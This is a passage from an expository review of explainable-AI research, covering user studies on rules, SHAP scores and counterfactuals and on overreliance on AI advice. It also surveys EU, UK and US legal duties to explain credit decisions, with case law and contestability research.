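Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they used the explanations. Some of those shown weights did rough sums and ignored small contributions. One said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" when the total was close to zero. Others skipped the arithmetic and remembered which features pushed the answer in which direction. The directions are easy to remember, which helps explain why hiding the weights did so little harm.

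Students with a decision tree started at the top and followed the branches. This was quick when they could see the tree, but from memory they had to recall a feature and a threshold at every step, and one mistake could send them down the wrong branch. To reverse an answer, some changed a feature's value to cross the threshold at the top of the tree, and others used the last threshold on the path. Many people repeated a change from an earlier trial, even though it might not suit the new case.

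The researchers turned these strategies into a computer model of a participant. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with people's when the task was to predict an output and 0.72 when the task was to reverse one. According to the model, people who had rules repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of the reversal trials.

The simulations also suggest that participants could read the wine tree correctly and still fail, because it did not reliably show where the network's answers changed. Moving a feature across one of the tree's thresholds reversed the tree's own answer 61 per cent of the time, but the network's only 33 per cent. For simulated participants who calculated with the weights, the corresponding figures were 57 and 47 per cent. Part of the apparent difference in readability is therefore a difference in how faithfully the explanations represent the network.

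The experiment is less informative about Anchors and SHAP because it used explanations of the whole model, while those methods explain one decision at a time. It also tested whether people could predict the network's answers, not whether they could judge its advice. For example, participants scored a point for correctly predicting that the network would call a poisonous mushroom edible.

### When only the display changes

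An experiment that compares a rule shown as a sentence with a set of weights shown as a chart may be measuring the effect of the display instead of the type of explanation. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, tried to separate the effect of format. Their task used Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by testing a few and using the results to choose what to test next. The 213 participants adjusted the six settings of a simulated egg cooker to try to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg, with five attempts at each egg.

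All participants cooked three eggs with only the program's recommended settings, which were slightly wrong. They then cooked three more with an explanation as well, given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The success rate rose from 29 to 54 per cent. Neither the success rate nor the number of attempts people needed differed significantly between the formats.

The paper's title overstates both halves of this result. Failing to find a difference between formats doesn't prove they are equally good, though any difference was probably small for this task. The eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers varied the eggs to limit this, but people could still have become better at using the controls.

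The explanations also contained part of the answer. One gave target ranges for three settings, including a ratio of yolk to white between 0.6 and 0.7. This information would be useful in any format, and people who had it should do better than people who had to search the full range. An explanation of a loan decision rarely gives a loan officer such a direct hint about the right answer.

Differences in content may also explain some earlier results. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a 2021 comparison in which Jasper van der Waa and colleagues found slight advantages for rules over examples. Rules and examples give readers different information, so that result does not contradict the finding that format made little difference.

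### Explanations in loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared rules and weights by asking 288 people to accept or reject loan applications themselves. Each application had 11 features. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation: a chart of SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors, three counterfactuals or three similar past applicants.

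After eight practice loans with feedback, participants judged eight more for a small bonus per correct answer. The screen showed that the AI was 83 per cent accurate on its test data, but the researchers chose loans on which it was right only five times out of eight, to see whether people would follow it too readily.

No explanation improved accuracy significantly at the researchers' threshold of 0.01, which was strict because they were testing several hypotheses. The results for SHAP (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) would have passed the more usual threshold of 0.05, while rules and examples showed no such effect. This is weak evidence in favour of weights over rules.

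The paper's summary says that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but this claim rests on later analyses that the researchers had not planned. Those analyses are a good reason to run another experiment, but they cannot settle the question. Participants also rated counterfactuals, the explanations that came closest to improving decisions, as harder to understand than SHAP scores.

Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and another twelve complained that the rules lacked understandable reasoning. Doctors could have made the same complaint about MYCIN, which could show a rule but not explain why it existed. People who enjoy demanding thinking were no more accurate with explanations than anyone else.

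The AI's confidence affected whether people agreed with it much more than the explanations did. The odds of agreement were more than three times as high when the AI was confident. But its confidence was not a good guide to whether it was right, because it was also confident in two of its three wrong predictions.

Cau and Spano also describe a 2022 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Feature contributions worked best in that experiment, as long as participants already knew something about the subject. Most participants in the loan study had little or no experience approving loans, which may be one reason SHAP did not help them more.

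### Ranges instead of single changes

Röber and colleagues tested a newer form of explanation, the interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single changed input. Like a rule, it describes a region of inputs, but the output in that region would differ from the one being explained.

They randomly divided 236 people into four groups, which received no explanation, SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The experiment had three parts:

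1. Participants saw the details of 20 houses, the AI's estimate of each price and their group's explanation, and then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the details, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would say.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves.

In the first part, only the group with interval counterfactuals did significantly better than the group with no explanation. Their errors were smaller by about 0.16 standard deviations (on a transformed scale), compared with 0.12 for single counterfactuals and 0.10 for SHAP. The differences between the three explanations were not significant, although the paper describes intervals as clearly superior. Two methods can fall just on opposite sides of the significance threshold even if they work about equally well.

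In the second part, none of the explanations helped people predict either the price or the AI's estimate. There was no sign that any benefit from seeing the intervals on screen carried over to new houses. This may be the same problem people had with hidden rules in the wine and mushroom experiment.

In the third part, people who had seen interval counterfactuals let the AI decide more often than those who had seen no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, because every group then relied on the AI most of the time. The AI tended to make smaller errors than the participants, so relying on it was reasonable on average. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether the extra trust was warranted.

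### Is there a winner?

None of this supports ranking rules above weights in general, or the reverse. The best evidence for a difference concerns memory. People lose more when a tree disappears from view than when a set of weights does. This matters for a doctor who has to remember how a system behaves, but much less for a loan officer who has the explanation on screen.

The data matter because either form can help only as far as it matches the model. A weighted sum cannot exactly express "refuse unless the applicant is a man with good credit" because the effect of each fact depends on the other, although a threshold on the total, as in the bank's scorecard, solves the problem in this small case. A tree needs many branches to match a model that adds up small contributions from many features. It makes sense to check which form matches the model better before asking which one people prefer.

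The task matters as well. The rules in the wine experiment helped people predict the network's answers but were a poor guide to changing them. The egg experiment suggests that the display format matters little when the formats give people much the same information. Of these experiments, only the loan study directly compared how explanations affect people's decisions about whether to accept advice, and it found no significant difference.

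### Following wrong advice

An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that explanations make people accept advice more often without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), for example, found that explanations made people more likely to accept both. There are exceptions. In one experiment, scores for each feature led people to accept more correct advice without making them worse at overriding incorrect advice.

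Cau and Spano mention a 2023 study of income predictions in which people given feature-based explanations tended to rely too much on the AI when it was wrong. In a stock-trading experiment from the same year, this overreliance was worse with example-based explanations than with feature-based or rule-based ones, at least when the AI was confident. These results do not show that any one type of explanation is the most likely to cause overreliance.

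Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments. One cited by Mishra and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that explanations added no further improvement on average. Another, of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Mishra and colleagues' experiment shows how accuracy can rise while people become worse at catching errors. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them with a verdict based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose cars for which it was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the details, or both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

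| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by five percentage points from the first row to the last, but people also overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI every time. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the groups in the first and last rows would both have been about 56 per cent accurate.

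The written explanations are less clearly at fault than the separate verdicts. Across the groups, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The separate verdicts lowered that share from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent, a statistically significant drop.

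Participants treated agreement between the verdicts based on the photographs and the details as a sign that the AI was right. This was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. The reaction was understandable, since agreement between two sources is often informative in ordinary life. It is more worrying that seeing the two verdicts disagree did not make participants more careful.

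In general, a persuasive explanation can keep trust high even when it is wrong.

### When people can check the advice

Explanations do not always increase reliance on wrong advice. In Warren and colleagues' experiment on factual claims, four of the AI's eight verdicts were wrong, and participants could use each verdict or say that it needed more research. The group that saw a written justification of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent for the group that saw an account of why the AI was more or less certain and 35.5 per cent for the group that saw only the verdict and its certainty. The differences between groups were not significant.

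People in that experiment were also much better at telling right advice from wrong than those in the car and loan experiments. The table below covers all participants who received the AI's advice, with or without explanations.

| Experiment | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims (Warren and colleagues) | 73% | 36% |
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | 72% | 61% |
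| Loans (Cau and Spano) | 69% | 77% |

In the loan experiment, people followed wrong advice more often than right advice. The experiments are not strictly comparable, because asking for more research is easier than contradicting an AI outright. The loan figures also come from only eight applications, some of which may have misled people even without the AI. Still, results differed far more between these tasks than between types of explanation within any one task.

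One likely reason is that Warren and colleagues made the evidence easy to check. Each verdict came with the two documents the AI had based it on, and participants could open them on the same screen. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent followed the links. The loan applicants' details were also on the screen, but they could not confirm whether a person would repay.

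When people have the evidence in front of them, an explanation can help them find the AI's mistakes. "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic," one participant wrote. But explanations also reduced checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. This did not make their decisions measurably worse, perhaps because the documents were short and the explanations often summarised them well. Checking less could do more harm where an explanation leaves out important evidence.

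Another way to reduce reliance on wrong advice is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. A loan officer would have to write down a decision about Alice before the program displayed its own. Mishra and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. The officer would have to make that effort even on applications where the program was right.

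## What do laws require of an explanation?

In many countries Alice has a legal right to an explanation, though she cannot overrule the program as a loan officer can. What the bank must tell her depends on where she lives. The most detailed ruling comes from the European Union's highest court.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company in Austria refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor.

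CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to this information about certain automated decisions. The firm appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had already told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this did not enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score.

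The ruling did not get her an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new. CK went to court again, and this time the court appointed an expert to decide what a proper explanation would contain. The expert's list included:

- the data about her that the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
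- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had refused her for supposedly bad credit. The court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

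### What the firm had to explain

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Its main argument was that the purpose of an explanation is to help people use their GDPR right to contest a fully automated decision, which they cannot do properly if they don't understand the reasons for it. They must therefore be able to tell which of their data the firm used and, as the Court added in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the firm used them.

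A firm does not meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. But a system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining it. If the Austrian court confirmed that CK's real profile differed from the one she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

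The Court then suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not say that every firm must provide one or that one would always be enough.

Alice's case shows how the suggestion could conflict with the main rule. The Old Boys' Club Bank and its rival, which checks credit first, could both truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan only if her gender and her credit had both been different. But they applied different procedures, and only the rival used her credit data. Read strictly, the duty to describe the procedure "actually applied" requires the Old Boys' Club Bank to say that it rejected her for being a woman. The Court did not consider a case in which two procedures lead to identical decisions, so it is unclear whether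 telling her only what would have changed the decision would satisfy a judge.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A firm that considers information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

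This part of the ruling matters for SHAP because SHAP's reference population consists of other people's records. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that reusing old records to produce explanations may conflict with data protection law, which restricts the use of data for new purposes. They want regulators to settle the question, because otherwise the law would require good explanations while discouraging lenders from producing them. A basic counterfactual search has less of a problem, since it can use altered copies of the applicant's own record.

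### A right to explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank can fall outside it if a loan officer genuinely considers each application. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not have this limit. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes credit scoring. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

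BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's umbrella group for consumer organisations, explains that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so someone entitled to an explanation under the GDPR has to rely on that law. BEUC argues that the standard set in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, because both laws require "meaningful" explanations and both exist to help people use their other rights. It also wants explanations to reveal breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human supervision, and asks the EU for guidelines that say so. The argument from purpose is sensible, but BEUC is campaigning for this reading and no court is bound to accept it.

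It may be a long time before a court considers the question. Most of the Act's rules, including Article 86, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed some of them. It left the date for Article 86 unchanged but delayed the definition of a high-risk system, which now applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides about the proposed delay, no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

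Even after that date, Alice might not benefit, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private bank has no such deadline, so as the rule is worded, it could avoid Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old scoring model without significantly changing the design.

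### Credit law in the EU and the UK

Borrowers in the EU have a more immediate right under the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026. The legal scholar Sargeant notes in *Mind the Gap* that lenders that use automated processing to assess people must give them a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The right applies even if a person makes the final decision.

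The EU is considering loosening the GDPR's rules on automated decisions as part of a wider package. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. For now, the right that CK relied on is still in force.

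The United Kingdom has already loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 ended the general restriction on solely automated decisions and kept the strongest protections for those that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. People can still ask for human intervention and contest a decision. Sargeant objects that lenders can discriminate through ordinary data that are correlated with a protected trait. The strongest protections would not cover Alice's case, because sex itself is not special category data, although equality law would still forbid the bank's policy. Sargeant would prefer a right to reasons for every refusal of credit, whether by a person or a machine.

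### Specific reasons in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and a lender cannot merely say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

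The commentary also requires lenders to name factors they actually considered and forbids them to leave out a principal reason. The bank would not be allowed to give "bad credit" as its reason for refusing Alice, because it never looked at her credit. It refused her because of her sex, which the same Act forbids.

In other respects, American law requires little of lenders. They do not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, or what would have changed the decision. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason even if the applicant cannot tell whether it was too short.

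The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not avoid giving reasons by using a model too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that they could not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how this applies to complex models. States can add their own duties. Colorado's SB 26-189, for example, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

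### Which methods fit which duties?

None of these laws names a method. The table gives a judgement of how well each kind of explanation fits each duty.

| Duty | Rule | Attribution | Counterfactual | Causal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure actually applied | Good, if read from the system itself | Poor alone | Possible, on the Court's suggestion | Good, if based on the real procedure |
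| AI Act, Article 86: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Main elements only | Main elements only | Main elements only | Both, if it includes what staff did |
| Consumer Credit Directive: logic, risks and effects | Logic | Effects | Effects | Logic and effects |
| United States: principal reasons actually considered | Good, if read from the system itself | Good, if stable | Poor alone | Good, if based on the real procedure |

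What matters most about a rule is where it comes from. A short trace such as "not male, so reject" describes what the bank did and is concise enough for the Court of Justice. A full trace of a neural network would be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court rejected. An anchor or an abductive explanation might give Alice a reason that the bank never considered, which would be a problem under both the GDPR and Regulation B.

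Attributions suit American refusal letters, because a lender can rank the factors and report the top four. But the ranking has to be stable. A lender could not truthfully report both of the lists that Hwang and colleagues got by running SHAP twice on one refusal. In Europe, attributions are weaker on their own. Giving Alice her two SHAP scores of −1/8 amounts to telling her that her gender and credit had equal weight, which is much like the statement the Austrian court found inadequate in CK's case.

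Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure, which most of these methods do not provide. SHAP, Anchors and counterfactuals explain a model's output, but the system's role also depends on how people use that output. A program that a loan officer overrules in one case out of three has a different role from one whose advice the officer always follows. The bank has to find out from its own records how often the officer overrules the program. It could also use those records to build a causal explanation, by examining whether the officer would have decided differently if the program had given different advice.

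No explanation method automatically covers the "risks" that the Consumer Credit Directive mentions. A lender could add a warning about how reliable the assessment is, in the style of the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored how well ten explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as how stable its explanations are, and a legal expert on the team decided which properties each article requires. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature.

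For Article 86, the expert judged that an explanation must name only features that influenced the output, leave out none that did, remain stable and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counts as half a requirement. The researchers divided each rating by 5 and calculated a score for each of three categories:

category score = Σ (legal weight × rating) / Σ (legal weights)

A full requirement has a weight of 1 and a partial one 0.5. The overall score is the average of the three categories. These are the results for six of the methods, worked out from the published ratings:

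| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP scores) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CEM (contrastive explanations) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, with four very different methods nearly tied behind it. Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. However, they did not vary the ratings, some of which are doubtful. SHAP got 5 out of 5 for naming only features that influence the output, but Létoffé and colleagues showed that it can give a large score to a feature irrelevant to the decision. SHAP also got 4 for stability, while Anchors, DiCE and CEM got 1 because their searches involve chance.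 But SHAP usually relies on random samples too. If its stability rating were also 1, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors.

The comparison is also limited to methods that work on any black box, so it leaves out readable models and proven explanations. It includes no method that uses a causal model of the bank's procedure. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The scores work better as a shortlist of methods for a lender that already has a black box and needs to explain it.

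The Act sets different duties for companies that build high-risk systems: they must document how the whole system works and give the organisations that use it instructions for interpreting its output. Methods such as Anchors and DiCE explain only one decision at a time, so Sovrano and colleagues exclude them from the comparison for the documentation duty. SHAP again scores highest for both duties, followed by RuleSHAP. The researchers suggest keeping SHAP results in the technical file and summarising them for readers as rules or small decision trees.

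Bauer and colleagues propose that accredited, independent intermediaries, rather than lenders, produce the explanations for refused loans. When several methods give plausible but different accounts of a refusal, a lender can choose the one that blames the borrower or hides discrimination. Under the proposal, the borrower would receive feature contributions, realistic counterfactuals and a statement of their limits. A separate report for the regulator would cover the whole model, including how it treats different groups, without revealing its source code.

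## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

European law gives people explanations largely so that they can contest decisions, as the Court of Justice held in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An explanation describes how a decision came about. To contest it, a person also needs a standard that the decision failed to meet, such as a bank's lending policy or a law against discrimination. Justifying a decision means showing that it meets such a standard, which is a different task from explaining it.

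### Real reasons and good reasons

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski argues that people need a justification when a bank refuses them credit. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons they can offer for it (the context of justification). A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the result follows, but doesn't have to explain what happened in their brain. Górski wants banks to justify their decisions in the same way. Polish courts cannot simply report that an expert they consulted decided the matter, and he thinks banks should not be able to do this with credit scores they buy from others.

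A technical explanation can leave open whether a decision was wrong. An applicant who learns that age contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal still doesn't know whether the bank was allowed to consider age. Leonelli similarly objects that post-hoc methods show what influenced a prediction but not whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. A duty to justify decisions might have helped in the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families. According to Górski, the authorities relied on the results because "computer said so".

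A justification can be sound and still misdescribe the decision. The Old Boys' Club Bank could write to Alice that it refused her because it lends only to people with good credit and hers is bad. The facts would be true, the stated rule lawful and the conclusion valid, even if the bank had refused her for another reason. Górski also suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to keep them accurate. A bank could then send a convincing letter with every refusal at almost no cost, so it would matter even more whether the letter gave the real reason.

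Administrative law connects the two. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how American courts judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those reasons later, but it may not supply new ones. Under the same rule, a bank could not defend its refusal of Alice by citing her credit, even though that would have been a good reason. Górski's proposal needs a similar condition.

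### Four ways to be wrong

A decision may be wrong because of incorrect data, a computing error, a model that is inaccurate for the person concerned, or an unlawful ground. The table shows roughly which of these faults each kind of explanation would reveal.

| Fault | Rule | Attribution | Counterfactual | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The error, if the rule cites the wrong value | That the feature mattered, not that its value is wrong | The error, if the suggested change is already true of the person | Whether correcting the value would change the decision |
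| Computing error | The faulty step, if the rule comes from a full trace | Little | Little | The faulty step, if the account covers it |
| Model wrong about this person | A warning, if the rule is odd | A warning, if a feature counts in an odd direction | A warning, if a trivial change reverses the decision | That the model's pattern does not apply to this person |
| Unlawful ground | The ground, unless another valid rule omits it | A hint | The ground, if changing it alone reverses the decision | The ground, if based on the real procedure |

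*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines how well counterfactuals expose such faults. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require only that the information show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review.

In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are supposedly too high for her income. The bank may have used old figures or the wrong formula. If it tells her the debt-to-income ratio it would have accepted, she can see that hers is already lower. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she won't see the error. Huang and Grote recommend simply showing applicants the data on file. That would not catch a fault later in the program, and a rule or a counterfactual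 would then accurately describe the faulty program. To find the fault, someone would have to follow a trace or repeat the calculation independently.

A model that is usually right can still be wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The explanation helps him contest the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

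*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) goes further and asks for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. It proves that counterfactuals don't provide such evidence, even when combined with sound common sense. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, a counterfactual shows that it would have lent to a nearly identical one, and we know that the two should get the same decision. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's approval. LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve somebody's chances, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for that person or similar applicants, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision.

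Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. One is proof that the data were wrong, along with a chance to rerun the model on the correct data. Another is information that was not part of the model's input, such as the early drafts of an essay that a program has flagged as cheating. Yaojun's diagnosis is this second kind of evidence, and no explanation of the model could have supplied it.

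The last is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender could have ended up with any of 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. In general,

P( a randomly chosen model is wrong ) ≥ min( share that approve, share that refuse )

An applicant should know this, but the bound can never exceed one half, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It can also understate a strong case. If 90 of 100 models would approve her and the lender uses one of the ten that would refuse, the bound is only 0.1.

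Their framework would do little for Alice, because it holds lenders to their own principles, and one of her bank's principles is to refuse women. The framework doesn't cover discrimination, which is left to other research.

### Asking the model several times

A counterfactual is most useful when a decision was made on unlawful grounds. Being told "you would have got an interview if you were white" may be enough to contest a rejection. But an employer can avoid disclosing this. Huang and Grote imagine a company that would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that he should be able to use the second fact even if the company's software counts the first as the smaller change.

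Someone who wants to show that a decision was discriminatory must first find out whether it depended on protected characteristics, and checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough. For example, a company that interviews only white men would still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were different. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

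Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own queries to the model. The number of queries would have to be limited, since enough of them could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information. A case worker who knew the model and the law could help people choose what to ask. For example, Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on employers' personality tests and might not have realised that his illness was relevant to the tests.

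With three queries, Alice could learn that the bank would refuse a man with bad credit and a woman with good credit, but lend to a man with good credit. The last two applicants differ only in gender, so the answers prove that the bank discriminates, which should be enough to trigger a review. But they don't prove that it discriminated against Alice, because the rival bank, which checks credit first, would give the same three answers.

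A review might not get her the loan either. If the bank reconsidered her application without regard to gender, it would still refuse her because of her credit. The bank refused her for an unlawful reason, but its decision was right by the standards of an ordinary lender. She therefore has good grounds to complain about how the bank treated her, but only a weak claim to the loan itself.

### The bank chooses the explanation

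The bank can truthfully tell Alice that her bad credit was sufficient for refusal, even though nobody looked at it. "Bad credit" and "woman" are both valid abductive explanations, and the bank, whose conduct is in question, can choose which one to give her.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a company's conflict of interest undermines the post-hoc explanations it gives. Everybody wants the most informative explanation when engineers are debugging their own model, but a company that a customer might sue wants one that is hard to contest. The company can choose among explanation methods, settings, reference populations and even equally accurate models, and it can give a respectable reason for each choice.

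In experiments on German credit data with 20 features, a common kind of black box had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Of several counterfactuals generated from boosted trees for one typical applicant, fewer than half also worked for logistic regression. On breast cancer data, the SHAP scores of a model that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels. In general, a company can make post-hoc explanations look acceptable even when the model is not.

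A court could remove much of this freedom by fixing the method. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Regional Court of Bayreuth in Germany ordered a credit bureau to disclose what a person's score would have been without each item of data. For Alice, though, this method would wrongly suggest that neither item mattered, since either one alone is enough for a refusal.

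Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. Even checking whether an explanation is accurate requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can choose her own tests. This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant usually can't query the model. For her, the company's explanation still has one use, because it commits the company to a statement that an examiner may later prove false.

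### Records and audits

An auditor who can only query the Old Boys' Club Bank's model cannot distinguish it from the rival's. The auditor also needs a log of what the bank did with Alice's application. An entry such as "no credit check, not male, refused" would settle the question and match the result of the causal test.

Brandes calls a record of a decision sufficient if it is true and if an outsider, given nothing except that record and whatever it refers to, could explain the decision, tell what people may rely on it for, work it out again and challenge it. Such a record allows someone who was not there to find a mistake in the decision, but it does not make the decision right.

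Software can check only part of this. Brandes tested a format he had designed for such records. Its built-in check rejected every record that lacked a required field, but accepted one whose fields for the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were blank. He also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no text explained why the case fell under the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty".

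A false record can pass every automatic check. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting them to look better. He recommends comparing a log with records that the decision-maker does not write. If the bank gets its credit reports from an outside bureau, the bureau's log would show that the bank never requested Alice's report.

### What group statistics reveal

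Statistics are the best evidence of how the bank treats women, though they are a poor guide to why it refused Alice. Comparing approval rates for men and women with good credit reveals the policy at either bank. If the bank has never checked women's credit, the auditor will need to get that information elsewhere.

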